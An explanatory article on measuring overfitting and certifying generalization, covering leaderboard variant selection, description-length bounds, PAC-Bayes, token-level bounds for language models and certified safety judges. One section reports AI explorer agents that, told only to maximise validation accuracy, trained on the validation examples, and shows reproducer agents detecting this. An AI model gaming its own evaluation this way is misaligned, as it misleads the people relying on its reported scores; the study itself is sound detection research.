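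Researchers also forget, or ignore, most of what they see, whereas the majority vote needs all 1,000 answers. Zrnic and Hardt proved better guarantees for designers who can't make arbitrary use of answers from long ago. In the extreme case, where the next design depends only on the last ten yes-or-no answers, there are at most 1,024 designs it could be. Real teams fall between that case and full use of every answer, because the current best model preserves some of the information from old tests. Blum and Hardt suggest a related reason: a researcher who checks only whether a new model clearly beats the old one is in effect running the Ladder by hand.

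Mania and colleagues expect the full explanation to combine several of these reasons. These reasons make the good record of benchmarks less surprising, but most of them describe designers' habits, so a verifier who wants a guarantee for a particular system has to know that its designers had those habits.

### Tuning on small data sets

More recent evidence shows that repeated testing does harm when there are few examples. Schneider and colleagues studied programs that use scores on held-back validation examples to tune *hyperparameters*, the settings of a learning algorithm that training itself doesn't adjust. They call it *overtuning* when the setting finally chosen does worse on separate test data than one that had the best validation score earlier in the search.

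A reanalysis of the records of seven large published studies left out the 38.5% of runs in which tuning had hardly improved the test results. Of the remaining runs, about 60% showed no overtuning. In about 10%, overtuning was severe, and the search ended on a setting that did worse than the one it started from. One study showed almost no overtuning, while in two others it affected over half of the runs.

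Nearly all these searches used random settings or a fixed grid, so the harm did not come from long transcripts. Recording which of 500 settings was picked takes only nine bits. But the smallest data sets that Schneider and colleagues examined closely had 500 examples, and a simple split left 100 of them for validation. Nine bits on 100 examples give a margin of 21 points, far more than the difference between two reasonable settings. With 5,000 examples, 1,000 of them for validation, the margin is 6.8 points. In Schneider and colleagues' statistical model, the larger data sets roughly halved the odds of overtuning, and averaging the score over 25 splits instead of one reduced the odds by about 38%.

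A search that uses earlier scores to choose the next setting is fully adaptive. Schneider and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Schröder and colleagues that compared such a method with random search on 64 data sets. The adaptive method's validation scores were more inflated, but the settings it chose did slightly better on the test data. A setting with an inflated score can therefore still be a good choice, but its score can't serve as the guarantee.

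### The best of 27 private variants

Selective reporting can distort a ranking with even fewer bits. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users vote for the better of two anonymous chatbots' answers, and a statistical model turns the votes into ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could test many variants of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants in the month before it released Llama 4.

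Choosing one of 27 variants takes 4.8 bits. A test by Singh and colleagues, who submitted the same model twice under different names, helps estimate how much such a choice can inflate a rating. The two copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, each with an uncertainty of about 21 points either way, and four other models ranked between them. If those are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical variants would be rated about 20 points too high on average, and the chance that at least one was overrated by more than its stated uncertainty would be about even. Allowing for the 4.8 bits would widen the margin below the rating from 21 to about 33 points. This correction is modest, but it can affect the ranking when rivals are only a few points apart.

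When the variants differ in quality, part of the gain is real, because the company has found a better model. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, and we can't tell from the ratings alone how much of the difference was luck. Their simulations are weaker evidence than the experiment with identical copies. The paper puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the original plot assumed an arbitrarily chosen spread between variants. Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on any assumption about that spread.

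Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish the score of every variant and limit how many a company can test at once. Readers would then know the number of variants and could add the missing bits. If they see only the winner, they are in the same position as the verifier who heard about only one of the 1,024 guessers. The Arena could also remove the bias by discarding the votes that influenced the choice and rating the chosen variant on new votes.

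## Measuring a design by the instructions needed to reproduce it

Counting the bits that designers received from a test set requires a record of their tests, and nobody has one for a public benchmark. In *Compression Approaches to Generalization Questions in Deep Learning*, Arora (2021) estimates that people have tested 10 to 100 million models on ImageNet's test images. A record of that many exact scores would contain so many bits that the resulting bound would be vacuous.

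The description-length bound needs only a description of the final system. For a neural network, the obvious description is a list of its weights. ResNet-34, an image classifier, has about 20 million weights by Arora's count. Even at one bit per weight, the list would contain 400 bits for each of ImageNet's 50,000 test images, so this bound is vacuous too.

### Recipes instead of weights

A much shorter description is enough if the only worry is that the design was fitted to the test examples. Suppose a team writes a recipe that specifies the network's layout, the training method and settings such as the learning rate. Running the recipe on a fixed set of training examples, separate from the test examples, produces the weights. What the team learned from earlier test scores can affect the weights only through the recipe.

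The description-length bound therefore applies to the test score, with k as the length of the recipe in bits and m as the number of test examples. The training process is the decoder, which turns each recipe into one network without using the test examples. For a network with 20 million weights and a 1,000-bit recipe, k is 1,000.

Training also uses random numbers, for instance to set the initial weights. They add no bits if the team draws them once, without regard to the test set. If the team tries 1,000 random seeds and keeps the one with the best test score, the seed belongs in the recipe and adds ten bits.

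Measuring a system by the instructions needed to reproduce it doesn't work for training scores, because those instructions are also very short for a lookup table of the training examples. To turn a training score into a guarantee, a verifier still has to count the information in the weights.

### The referee who slept through the benchmark

The number of bits in a recipe depends on who or what will follow it. A computer is the natural choice, since the script that trains a network can be fairly short, but the script relies on large libraries of other people's code. Arora points out that the count must include any library written after ImageNet's test set appeared, because results on that test set may have influenced whoever wrote the library.

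In 2021, Arora and Yi Zhang instead proposed an imaginary human expert as the decoder. Like Rip van Winkle, this expert has been asleep since the test set was created and knows nothing discovered after that date, which for ImageNet is 2012. They define a network's description length as the number of bits in the shortest text from which the expert could build a network that performs about as well, using the public training data.

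The referee must be informed, meaning he knows everything anyone knew in 2012 about mathematics, statistics and neural networks. A referee who had never learned calculus would need a very long explanation. According to Arora and Zhang's blog post, *Rip van Winkle's Razor, a Simple New Estimate for Adaptive Data Analysis*, an informed referee can follow "SGD with momentum 0.9", which names a standard training method and one of its settings. He can also look up a technique from a book's ISBN and a page number.

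The referee must also be unbiased, which means he knows nothing discovered since he fell asleep. Batch normalization, which rescales the numbers inside a network, was invented after 2012. Experts today need only its name, but it may have become popular because it raised scores on ImageNet's test images. If so, a recipe that uses the name contains information about those images that the count leaves out. The lookup table with a one-bit codeword is an extreme case of the same mistake. The referee needs the full definition of batch normalization, so the count includes the bits in that definition.

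### Putting a price on the recipe

Arora and Zhang encode a formula as a graph that connects variables and operations with arrows. The graph for batch normalization has 12 points and 12 arrows. The arrows take 60 bits, and the operations and one constant take 33, for a total of about 100 bits. The referee knows 25 mathematical operations and ten basic types of layer, so naming an operation takes 5 bits and naming a layer type takes 4. Repetition adds few bits because the recipe can define a block of layers once and then call for 36 copies in a row. The sequence of blocks that makes up ResNet-152, a 152-layer network, takes only 86 bits.

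The length of English instructions can be measured at one bit per character, which is roughly what the best language models of 2019 needed to encode Wikipedia. It can also be measured at ten bits per word, which assumes that a vocabulary of 875 words is enough, as it is in the Simplified Technical English of aircraft maintenance manuals.

ResNet-152 has a top-5 error of 4.49% on the 50,000 test images, meaning that the correct label is missing from its five best guesses that often. Arora and Zhang bound its true top-5 error at 7.39% with a count of 426 bits and at 8.49% with a count of 729. Their bound takes account of the low error rate, unlike the square-root form, which would give about 10% for 426 bits. If p is the bound, it solves

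p = observed error + √( 2p(1 − p) · (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m )

At 95% confidence, this equation reproduces both figures to within about 0.05 points. It does not include the number of models tested.

The recipe's length in bits is open to dispute. The blog post counts 1,032 bits for ResNet-152, which gives a bound of 9.49%, but acknowledges that others could "quibble about the coding assumptions". Arora's slides describe the smaller ResNet-34 in 190 words, counted as about 2,500 bits. At that length, the equation would give ResNet-152 a bound of 13.5%. This is three times the observed error but still far from vacuous, so for ImageNet the conclusion holds under a sixfold change in the count. It would not hold on a small test set such as CIFAR-10's 10,000 images, where, with 2,500 bits, even an observed error of 5% gives a bound of about 28%.

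Another problem is that one bit per character is an average, while the proof requires an actual code. Someone would have to choose a method for encoding text as bits without using anything learned from the test set, then apply it to this particular text. The language models behind the figure did not appear until 2019. Arora and Zhang expect technical English to be even more predictable than Wikipedia, but they did not measure it.

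Arora and Zhang also wrote the descriptions after the networks had succeeded. The wording can be chosen afterward, but the language must be fixed in advance, and they compiled the referee's vocabulary in 2021, when they knew which ingredients had done well on ImageNet. This probably makes little difference to the bound. If they could have chosen among 1,000 equally natural vocabularies, the choice adds ten bits to the description length.

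Arora and Zhang call their result an estimate, and the referee is the weakest part of the argument for it. Nobody can find an expert who has learned nothing since 2012, so we can't check whether the text is enough to rebuild the network or omits a detail that today's readers would fill in without noticing. Even if the text is enough, the theorem covers the network that the referee would build, which may differ from the one its designers published.

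### An AI agent as the referee

In June 2026, Bertran, Roth and Wu replaced the imaginary referee with an AI agent that anyone can start fresh and test. Their experiment has three roles, all filled by copies of Claude Opus, a language model that can write and run code.

The *explorer* receives training data and a training script. It changes the script, trains a model, sees the model's score on a set of validation examples, and repeats this for up to several hundred rounds. The *compressor* reads the explorer's logs and best script and writes a prompt, a set of instructions limited to 64 or 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). The *reproducer* is a fresh agent that receives only this prompt, the training data and some starter code. It never sees a validation score, and it is told not to search over seeds or settings. The researchers then score its model on the validation examples and on a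 separate holdout set that no agent has seen.

The prompts are dense. One for CIFAR-10 lists a small network's layers, learning rate and batch size. One for a language model begins "12L 768 6h128 rope", which is shorthand for 12 layers, a width of 768 and other details of the layout.

The eight data sets included census data, film reviews, photographs and encyclopedia text. The explorers set 41 records on them, and the researchers tried to reproduce each one. With prompts limited to 32 tokens, the reproducer beat the explorer's validation result or came within a relative 5% of it in 38 of the 41 cases. Doubling the limit to 64 tokens gave the same total. Two of the three failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10.

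A capable agent might have done as well without any prompt, so the researchers also ran reproducers with the strategy left blank on six of the data sets. These did about as well as the explorer's first attempt. On the film reviews, for example, they reached 91.1% accuracy on the holdout set, against 90.5% for the explorer's first model, while later explorers reached about 94% on the validation examples. The prompts therefore contained useful information, but most of the accuracy came from the agent's own knowledge.

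That knowledge is also a reason for caution, because Claude has learned from papers written long after 2012 and so isn't unbiased about ImageNet or CIFAR-10. Some of the techniques it knows are ones that did well on the same public images the researchers took their validation sets from, and it may have memorised some of the images' labels. The gene-expression data avoid this problem because the researchers generated them artificially. The reproducer matched all four of the explorer's records on those data, which is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on contamination, though it comes from a single data set.

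### One bit of feedback per test

Bertran, Roth and Wu also tested a version that limited what the explorer could learn. The explorer saw only "improved" or "did not improve" after each test, as with the Ladder, and had to stop after 50 tests or seven improvements. On all eight data sets, its final models did as well on the holdout set as those of explorers that saw full scores, or slightly better.

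This experiment gives a guarantee for the explorer's own model without a reproducer. The first test always counts as an improvement, so when a run reaches its seventh improvement, the other six are among the remaining 49 tests. They can be placed in C(49, 6), or about 14 million, ways, so the transcript is 24 bits long. On CIFAR-10, with 5,000 validation examples, the explorer's last model scored 93.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of 91.4% to 95.9%.

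On the five classification data sets, the intervals extended about 0.6 to 2.5 points from the score. The validation and holdout scores differed by at most 1.9 points, and always by less than the interval allowed. The guarantee holds only if the researchers choose the limits of 50 tests and seven improvements before the experiment starts.

### Explorers that train on the validation data

If an explorer's advantage comes from details of the validation examples, a reproducer that has never seen those examples should fail to match it. To test this, the researchers gave explorers the validation examples with their labels and told them their sole objective was to maximise validation accuracy. For several data sets they also made overfitting easier by adding wrong labels or by shrinking the validation set, to only 200 examples for CIFAR-10.

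The explorers soon began training on the validation examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better, in relative terms, than the holdout result. The researchers gave fresh reproducers prompts of up to 128 tokens and raised an alarm whenever the explorer's validation result beat the reproducer's by more than 5%. The alarm went off at all 38 overfitted checkpoints and at 6 of the other 64.

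This is a clear success against a crude form of overfitting. An explorer that trains on the validation examples gains an advantage that a short text cannot convey to an agent without those examples. A team that tries thousands of settings and keeps a lucky one is harder to catch, because "use seed 4,817" fits easily into a prompt and a reproducer could repeat the lucky score. The alarm then does not go off, and the only protection is the bound, which counts the bits in the seed. The 102 checkpoints also come from only eight tasks, and successive checkpoints in a run share most of their code, so the 100% detection rate rests on fewer than 102 independent cases.

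### What a 32-token prompt guarantees

The description-length bound for a prompt applies to the reproducer's model. When the explorer's model gets the same score, it is reasonable to suspect that its design also contains little information about the validation set, but the theorem does not rule out other explanations. Bertran, Roth and Wu make this distinction. A team that wants the guarantee can therefore deploy the reproducer's model and discard the explorer's.

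A 32-token prompt can take more bits than Arora and Zhang's shorter count for ResNet-152. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the count treats every prompt as equally likely, each token takes 15.6 bits and the prompt takes 500. If the reproducer's model errs on 6% of 5,000 validation examples, its true error is at most 19% at 95% confidence. If the team had fixed the prompt before drawing the examples, the bound would be 6.6%.

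The uniform count is wasteful because almost all sequences of 32 tokens are gibberish. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, instead use a language model as the prior. A prompt's weight is its probability P under the model, which is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Under the bound with unequal weights, the prompt then counts as log₂(1/P) bits, provided that the language model has learned nothing from the examples.

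Akinwande and colleagues applied this to CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with text. To build a classifier, a designer writes a short text for each category, and CLIP picks the category whose text fits the image best. Only the texts depend on the training images, so a bound computed from the training score needs to count only them. On ImageNet, the bound guaranteed an error of at most 32%, within six percentage points of the measured test error. Earlier bounds whose priors did not depend on the data had been 93% or higher.

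*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) gives an idea of how much a language-model prior can shorten a description. It uses Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to measure how many bits are needed to encode prompts for detecting hate speech. "Does this input contain hate speech?" takes 57 bits, or 39 if the model first reads a sentence about the task. With the same introduction, a 30-word prompt takes 120 bits, about a quarter of its length under a uniform code. The table shows what this reduction would do for a model with an observed error of 6%, at 95% confidence, if a 32-token recipe also took 120 bits.

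| How the prompt is priced | Bits | Bound with 5,000 examples | Bound with 50,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed before the draw | 0 | 6.6% | 6.2% |
| Language-model prior | 120 | 11% | 7.5% |
| All prompts equally likely | 500 | 19% | 9.2% |

The middle row is probably optimistic for the prompts in the agent experiment, because a language model predicts ordinary English much more easily than a string such as "6h128". Bertran, Roth and Wu leave this calculation to future work. A compressor given the number of bits needed to encode each token might do better by writing longer prompts in plainer English.

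A good prior helps less when examples are scarce. Madras and colleagues searched for prompts that minimised an error bound, with at most 160 labelled comments to test each one. The best prompt was "Is this hate speech?", which takes only 25 bits to encode. It misclassified 13.1% of the comments used in the search and 11.2% of separate test comments, but the bound on its true error was 46.8% at 90% confidence. Their formula was looser than the exact calculation, which would give about 34%. For a prompt fixed beforehand, the same error rate on the search comments would give a bound of about 17%.

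The search that considered only accuracy chose the 30-word prompt, which was wrong on 8.7% of the comments it was tuned on and 14.1% of the test comments. The four-word question did worse than this prompt in the search but better on the test comments. This is a single comparison on a small data set, but it is what one would expect if the longer prompt had partly fitted the comments used to choose it.

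## Guarantees for neural networks from compressed weights

Training changes a network's weights, unlike writing a prompt for a frozen model. A guarantee computed from the training examples must therefore count everything those examples contributed to the weights.

Listing the weights takes far too many bits to give a useful bound. A network with 8 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes 128 billion bits to describe. It would have to handle about 9 trillion examples without error to get a 1% bound on its true error. BeaverTails, a public collection of chatbot answers labeled for safety, has about 300,000 training examples, so the description uses over 400,000 bits per example. For two equally common labels, the bound is already vacuous at one bit per example.

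Most of the bits in a trained network's weights carry little information about the examples. Small changes to the weights often barely affect the network's predictions, so many of the digits could have been different. A team can round off the unneeded digits and compress the rest, or it can leave the unneeded ones unspecified and certify a whole range of weight settings at once. The second approach requires a bound for distributions over systems.

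### PAC-Bayes bounds

"PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", the usual name for Valiant's criterion for learning. In a *PAC-Bayes* bound, the designer chooses a prior P before the draw, as in the description-length bound with unequal weights. After studying the examples, the designer chooses a second distribution Q, called the posterior, instead of a single system. To label an input, one draws a system from Q and uses its answer. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give David McAllester's bound, with a later improvement by Andreas Maurer, in a form equivalent to this:

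average true error ≤ average observed error + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / 2m )

Both averages are over systems drawn from Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds for every Q at once, so the designer may use any method to choose Q. The new term is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far Q has moved from P:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(c) · ln( Q(c) / P(c) )

The sum runs over all systems c. Dividing the result by ln 2 converts it into bits.

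Suppose a network has 1,000 weights of 16 bits each, and P gives all 2^16,000 settings equal probability. Training fixes the first 4 bits of each weight, and the other 12 hardly matter. The designer can then choose a Q that gives equal probability to the 2^12,000 settings with those first 4 bits. Each is 2^4,000 times as probable under Q as under P, so the divergence is 4,000 bits instead of 16,000. With 100,000 examples at 95% confidence, this cuts the margin from 23.6 to 11.8 percentage points.

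The *bits-back argument* explains why the other 12,000 bits don't count toward the network's description length. Sending this network to a colleague still takes all 16,000 bits, but 12,000 of them can have any values, so the sender can use those to carry an unrelated message. The network itself therefore accounts for only 4,000 bits.

If Q puts all its probability on a single system c, the divergence is ln(1/P(c)), which is k ln 2 for a system with a k-bit description. The PAC-Bayes bound then becomes the description-length bound, apart from an extra ln(2√m) in the numerator. For 100,000 examples, this extra term is equivalent to about nine more bits of description.

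The proof replaces the union bound with an average over the prior. It measures the gap between an observed error q and a true error p by the divergence between two biased coins:

kl(q‖p) = q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) )

For any system chosen beforehand, the quantity e^(m · kl(q‖p)) averages at most 2√m over draws of the sample. Its average under P therefore has the same limit, because P doesn't depend on the sample. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average under P is at most 2√m/δ for the sample actually drawn. Finally, for any function f of the systems, the average of f under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under P. Taking f = m · kl(q‖p) gives

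kl(average observed error ‖ average true error) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / m

The square-root form follows because kl(q‖p) is at least 2(p − q)². The kl form is tighter, especially at low error rates.

### The first informative bounds

In 2001, Langford and Rich Caruana used PAC-Bayes to compute informative bounds for very small networks, with two hidden units. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) extended their approach to networks with millions of weights and only tens of thousands of training examples. The method searches for the weight distribution Q that minimises the bound. It works best when the trained network is at a flat minimum, where a wide range of nearby weight settings perform about equally well. The guarantee covers a randomised network that draws new weights from Q for each prediction.

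Other researchers compressed a single network instead. According to the review by Bazinet and colleagues, Arora and co-workers (2018) derived computable bounds for compressed networks from how well each layer tolerates disturbances. Zhou and co-workers (2019) used the length of the compressed network directly and obtained informative bounds for ImageNet. In 2022, Lotfi and co-workers tightened these bounds by training networks within a small subspace of the possible weights, rounding the result, and giving shorter descriptions higher prior probability. Their SubLoRA method (2024) extended the approach to language models by combining subspace training with LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains a much smaller correction to them.

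A network that has memorised random labels has no short description, because there are far fewer short descriptions than ways to label the sample. Unlike uniform bounds, which depend only on the hypothesis class, a compression bound can therefore give a good guarantee for a network trained on true labels and none for one that memorised random labels.

### Tokens that depend on each other

The early bounds for language models treated each document as one example, because documents can be roughly independent draws, unlike the tokens within them. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) reports that those bounds were vacuous for models with billions of weights, and that the compressed models those bounds covered wrote poor text. Treating each token as an example gives a far larger sample, so the models need less drastic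 compression. The paper obtains non-vacuous bounds this way for models as large as LLaMA2-70B.

The proof replaces independence with a *martingale*, the mathematical model of a fair game. Suppose a gambler reads a text one token at a time and bets on the next token at fair odds. The gambler may use everything read so far, but the expected gain on each bet is still zero, so the average gain per bet is likely to stay close to zero over a long text. The gambler's gain corresponds to the difference between a model's actual loss on the next token and its expected loss given the preceding text. If the model is fixed in advance, this difference has an expected value of zero at every position, even though the tokens depend on each other. Its average over billions of tokens is therefore small, and the description length extends the result to models chosen after training.

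The bound limits the expected average loss if the original source of the training text produced a new next token after each context in that text. Extending the bound to new documents requires also assuming that their contexts resemble those in the training text.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, sharpened the result by taking account of how much the loss varies from token to token. They studied *compute-optimal* training, in which the amount of text grows in proportion to the number of weights. As such models get larger, their losses vary less and rounding their weights does less damage, so the bound on the gap between training loss and expected loss shrinks. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, state the bound as

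expected loss ≤ training loss + C · ln V + (Σ + √2) · √C

Loss is the natural logarithm of 1/p, measured in *nats*, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. V is the number of different tokens, and Σ is a nonnegative term that reflects how the losses vary. C is the complexity per token, which is almost exactly k ln 2 divided by the number of training tokens when the description has k bits. The loss would be infinite if p were zero, so the guarantee applies to a slightly smoothed version of the model that gives every token some probability.

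The table shows the smallest gap the formula can certify, with Σ set to zero, for a model that reads text one character at a time. The model uses an alphabet of 96 characters and is trained on 20 tokens per weight, the usual ratio for compute-optimal training.

| Bits per weight | Smallest certified gap, in nats |
|---|---|
| 16 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 |

Guessing uniformly among the 96 characters gives a loss of 4.56 nats, so a bound that counts 16 bits per weight guarantees almost nothing. Finzi and colleagues got the best earlier results by rounding weights to 4 bits. Rounding alone can't go below one bit per weight.

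### Coding what a model learned

Qiu and colleagues point out that a network with billions of weights, trained on only a few examples from a known starting point, must be highly compressible even if its weights look complicated. An older method called *prequential coding* uses this idea. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first batch of training data using the network's current predictions, and both then train on that batch, so their networks stay identical. They repeat this for each batch until the receiver has the trained network without having received its weights.

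The prequential code uses log₂(1/p) bits for a token to which the model assigns probability p, so its total length is the area under the training loss curve. Its weakness is that it reproduces the exact training data. Even a perfect model couldn't predict much of any text, and the code needs bits for all of the unpredictable part. For three transformers with 100 million weights each, the code was longer than a file listing every weight at 32 bits.

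In *requential coding*, the network that the receiver will reconstruct, called the student, generates its own training data. The sender and receiver use the same random number generator, so they can both produce the same numbered list of candidate batches from the student. Only the sender has a second network, the teacher, which normally has the same architecture and trains on real data. The sender picks a candidate by a rule that gives the chosen batch the same distribution as text generated by the teacher, then transmits only the candidate's number. Both sides train the student on that batch and repeat the process.

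If the student and teacher make the same predictions, the first candidate will do, and the message takes only a few bits however unpredictable the text is. In general, the expected length of a message is at most

KL + 2 · log₂(1 + KL) + 5.21 bits

where KL is the divergence of the teacher's distribution over batches from the student's, measured in bits. Neither the number of weights nor the randomness of the data appears in the formula. On text and images, the requential code took one to two orders of magnitude fewer bits per token than the prequential code.

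Qiu and colleagues used these lengths in the token bound. For a character-level model with 247 million weights and 20 training tokens per weight, the certified gap was 0.26 nats. The formula implies that the code then takes less than half a bit per weight. A gap of this size means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct next character is, in expectation, lower than on the training text by a factor of at most about 1.3. When they fixed the training set at 2 billion characters and increased the model from 1.7 million to 247 million weights, the bound on the loss itself fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats.

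Larger models also needed fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same loss. In compute-optimal training, the number of bits per weight fell as models grew, roughly following a power law once the smallest models were excluded. If that trend continued indefinitely, the certified gap would shrink to zero, but the experiments stop at about a billion weights. But when a run went through the same 100 million tokens many times, the training loss kept falling while the code grew faster, and the bound was best after about one pass.

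The guarantee covers the student but not the teacher, which trained on the real data and has no comparably short code. Qiu and colleagues didn't produce the messages, because finding a suitable candidate takes about 2^KL attempts. If a code of 100 million bits covers 40,000 training steps, each step takes 2,500 bits on average, and no computer can search 2^2,500 candidates. Dividing the batches into small blocks makes the search easier but lengthens the code.

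Instead, they sampled directly from the teacher, which has the same effect on the student, and calculated how long the messages would have been. This is legitimate in principle because the bound only requires that a code fixed in advance exists. The reported figure is an estimated limit on the expected length, while the theorem uses the actual length. For a model with 100 million weights, they estimate that the two differ by less than 1% with 99% probability.

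### Certifying a network through a simpler one

A certificate for a compressed student is of limited use to someone who wants to deploy the original network. Bazinet and colleagues connect the two by measuring how often their answers differ. For classification, the original network can err on an input only if the compressed one also errs or the two disagree. Therefore

true error of the original ≤ true error of the surrogate + probability that they disagree

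The *surrogate* is any simpler system that already has a certificate. Estimating how often it disagrees with the original network takes fresh inputs but no labels. Suppose the certificate limits the surrogate's error to 12%, and the surrogate and the original network disagree on 300 of 10,000 fresh inputs. The exact test-set calculation limits their disagreement rate to 3.3%, so the original network errs on at most 15.3% of new inputs. If each of the two limits has 95% confidence, their sum has at least 90% confidence.

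The original network can have any architecture and be trained by any method. The experiments covered a small image network on MNIST, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and the language models DistilBERT and GPT-2 on Amazon reviews. The surrogates came from sample compression, compressed weights and PAC-Bayes. The resulting bounds were much tighter than earlier bounds that apply to an unmodified network.

The method can't show that a network is more accurate than its surrogate. If the original errs on 2% of inputs and the surrogate on 10%, they must disagree on at least 8%, so the bound, which adds this disagreement to the surrogate's error, can't be lower than 18%. The method is most useful when a simple system already does nearly as well as the network, and when labels are hard to get but unlabelled inputs are plentiful. With enough fresh labels, one could test the original network directly.

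### Regret as a measure of complexity

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, propose a measure that needs neither extra data nor a second network. They count the bits that prequential coding takes to encode the labels of a training set, assuming the receiver already has the inputs. They then subtract the number of bits the same labels would take using the finished network's predictions. The difference, called the *prequential regret*, is the number of extra bits used because the network had to learn during the transmission. The regret is low if the network learns its task from a few examples and high if it has to memorise each label separately.

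On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the regret closely followed the gap between true and observed error, with correlations above 0.9. This suggests that the regret could help predict which of several networks will do better on new data relative to its training score. But a correlation gives no upper limit on the error of any particular network. A measure that was always a hundred times the gap, or always a hundredth of it, would correlate with it perfectly.

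Yang and colleagues also prove that when training fits the labels almost perfectly, the expected regret is at least the description length of the trained weights, and that this length leads to a bound on the true error. The expectation is an average over samples that might have been drawn, but a team normally has only one sample and one value of the regret. The description length also uses a code based on how often training would produce each network, and these frequencies are unknown, like Langford and Blum's ideal weights.

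A team can't use its measured regret as k in the description-length bound. Qiu and colleagues discuss the same subtraction for language models and call it a heuristic, because the result is not the length of any code that could be used to rebuild the network. In their tests, the result was also well above the length of the requential code.

Even if the regret were a valid description length, the bound could be too loose to be useful. For example, if the labels of 50,000 images take one bit each to encode on average during learning and almost none at the end, the regret is about 50,000 bits, or one bit per example. The bound on the true error would then be about 50%.

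### An 80-bit safety judge

The certificates for language models bound next-token loss, which is different from the models' behavior. A model lowers its loss by predicting falsehoods that are common in the text. The loss is also measured on existing text, while a chatbot has to continue its own earlier sentences. Most chatbots have also been trained further, which makes them different models with longer descriptions.

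Some tasks related to conduct can be scored as right or wrong, such as deciding whether a response to a prompt is safe. A model that makes this decision is called a *judge*. Each example consists of a prompt, a response and a verdict, usually from people, and an error is a wrong decision by the judge. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) compute certificates for such judges from the same examples used to train them.

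They start with models already trained as safety judges and adapt them to the rules of a particular data set. The base model stays frozen and belongs to the decoder, so it adds no bits, provided it has learned nothing from the examples. In their shortest adaptation, training sets one number for each layer, which determines how far the layer's weights move in directions fixed beforehand.

One of the base models, Llama Guard 3 8B, has 32 layers. Lamb and colleagues round the 32 trained numbers to 2 bits each, for a total of 64 bits. Turning the rounded values back into weights also requires a 16-bit scale. Their method, LoRA-GT, uses one scale for all 32 layers, so the adaptation takes 80 bits. A standard method would store a separate scale for each layer and use 576 bits in total.

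The bound requires a prefix code, so the description must also include its own length. Encoding the length of an 80-bit description takes 11 bits, which brings the total to 91. The count in the experiments also includes the random seed, one bit to show whether the file was compressed, and up to five bits for choosing the best settings after seeing the results.

Suppose the judge errs on 10% of 10,000 training examples. Lamb and colleagues use the kl form of PAC-Bayes, with all of Q on one judge and a slightly smaller term in place of ln(2√m/δ). At 95% confidence, the right-hand side is

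(91 × 0.693 + ln((2 + √20,000)/0.05)) / 10,000 = (63.1 + 8.0) / 10,000 ≈ 0.0071

The largest p for which kl(0.10‖p) is at most 0.0071 is 13.95%, so the judge's true error is at most about 14%, even though training used all the examples. The table compares this bound with those for other descriptions at the same observed error.

| What depends on the examples | Bits | Bound on true error |
|---|---|---|
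| Nothing (fresh test) | 0 | 10.5% |
| 32 numbers with one shared scale | 91 | 14.0% |
| 32 numbers with a scale for each layer | 592 | 20.8% |
| Ordinary LoRA correction | over 800,000 | vacuous |

The figure for the fresh test uses the exact calculation. The kl form would give about 10.7%, and the square-root form 11.2%.

The adaptation also has to lower the observed error enough to offset the effect of its 91 bits on the bound. An unmodified base model is a fixed system, so the ordinary test-set bound applies to it. If that model erred on 13.4% of the same 10,000 examples, its bound would also be about 14%. An adaptation that lowers the observed error from 13.4% to 10% therefore doesn't improve the guarantee, although the scores suggest that it produces a better judge.

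### Certificates for five judges

Lamb and colleagues tested two sizes of Llama Guard 3 and three sizes of Qwen3Guard, ranging from 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights, on four benchmarks. Egida consists of attempts to make chatbots break their safety rules, with responses from ten models. OpenAI Moderation contains only user prompts. Aegis 2.0 and BeaverTails each contain prompts with responses from one older model.

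The table gives the range across the five judges. The certified adaptations have one to four numbers per layer, at 2 or 4 bits each.

| Benchmark | Training examples | Certified error, LoRA-GT | Test error, LoRA-GT | Test error, ordinary LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36–40% | 14–20% | 9–11% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 26–31% | 13–20% | 8–12% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 18–32% | 14–28% | 11–12% |
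| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 17–23% | 16–21% | 14–15% |

LoRA-GT gave a non-vacuous certificate in every case, and it was always the tightest. Its certified error was 19 to 24 points above the test error on Egida and less than 2 points above it on BeaverTails. Ordinary LoRA's bound was vacuous in every case, even with 300,000 examples, because its descriptions there were 0.8 million to 28 million bits long.

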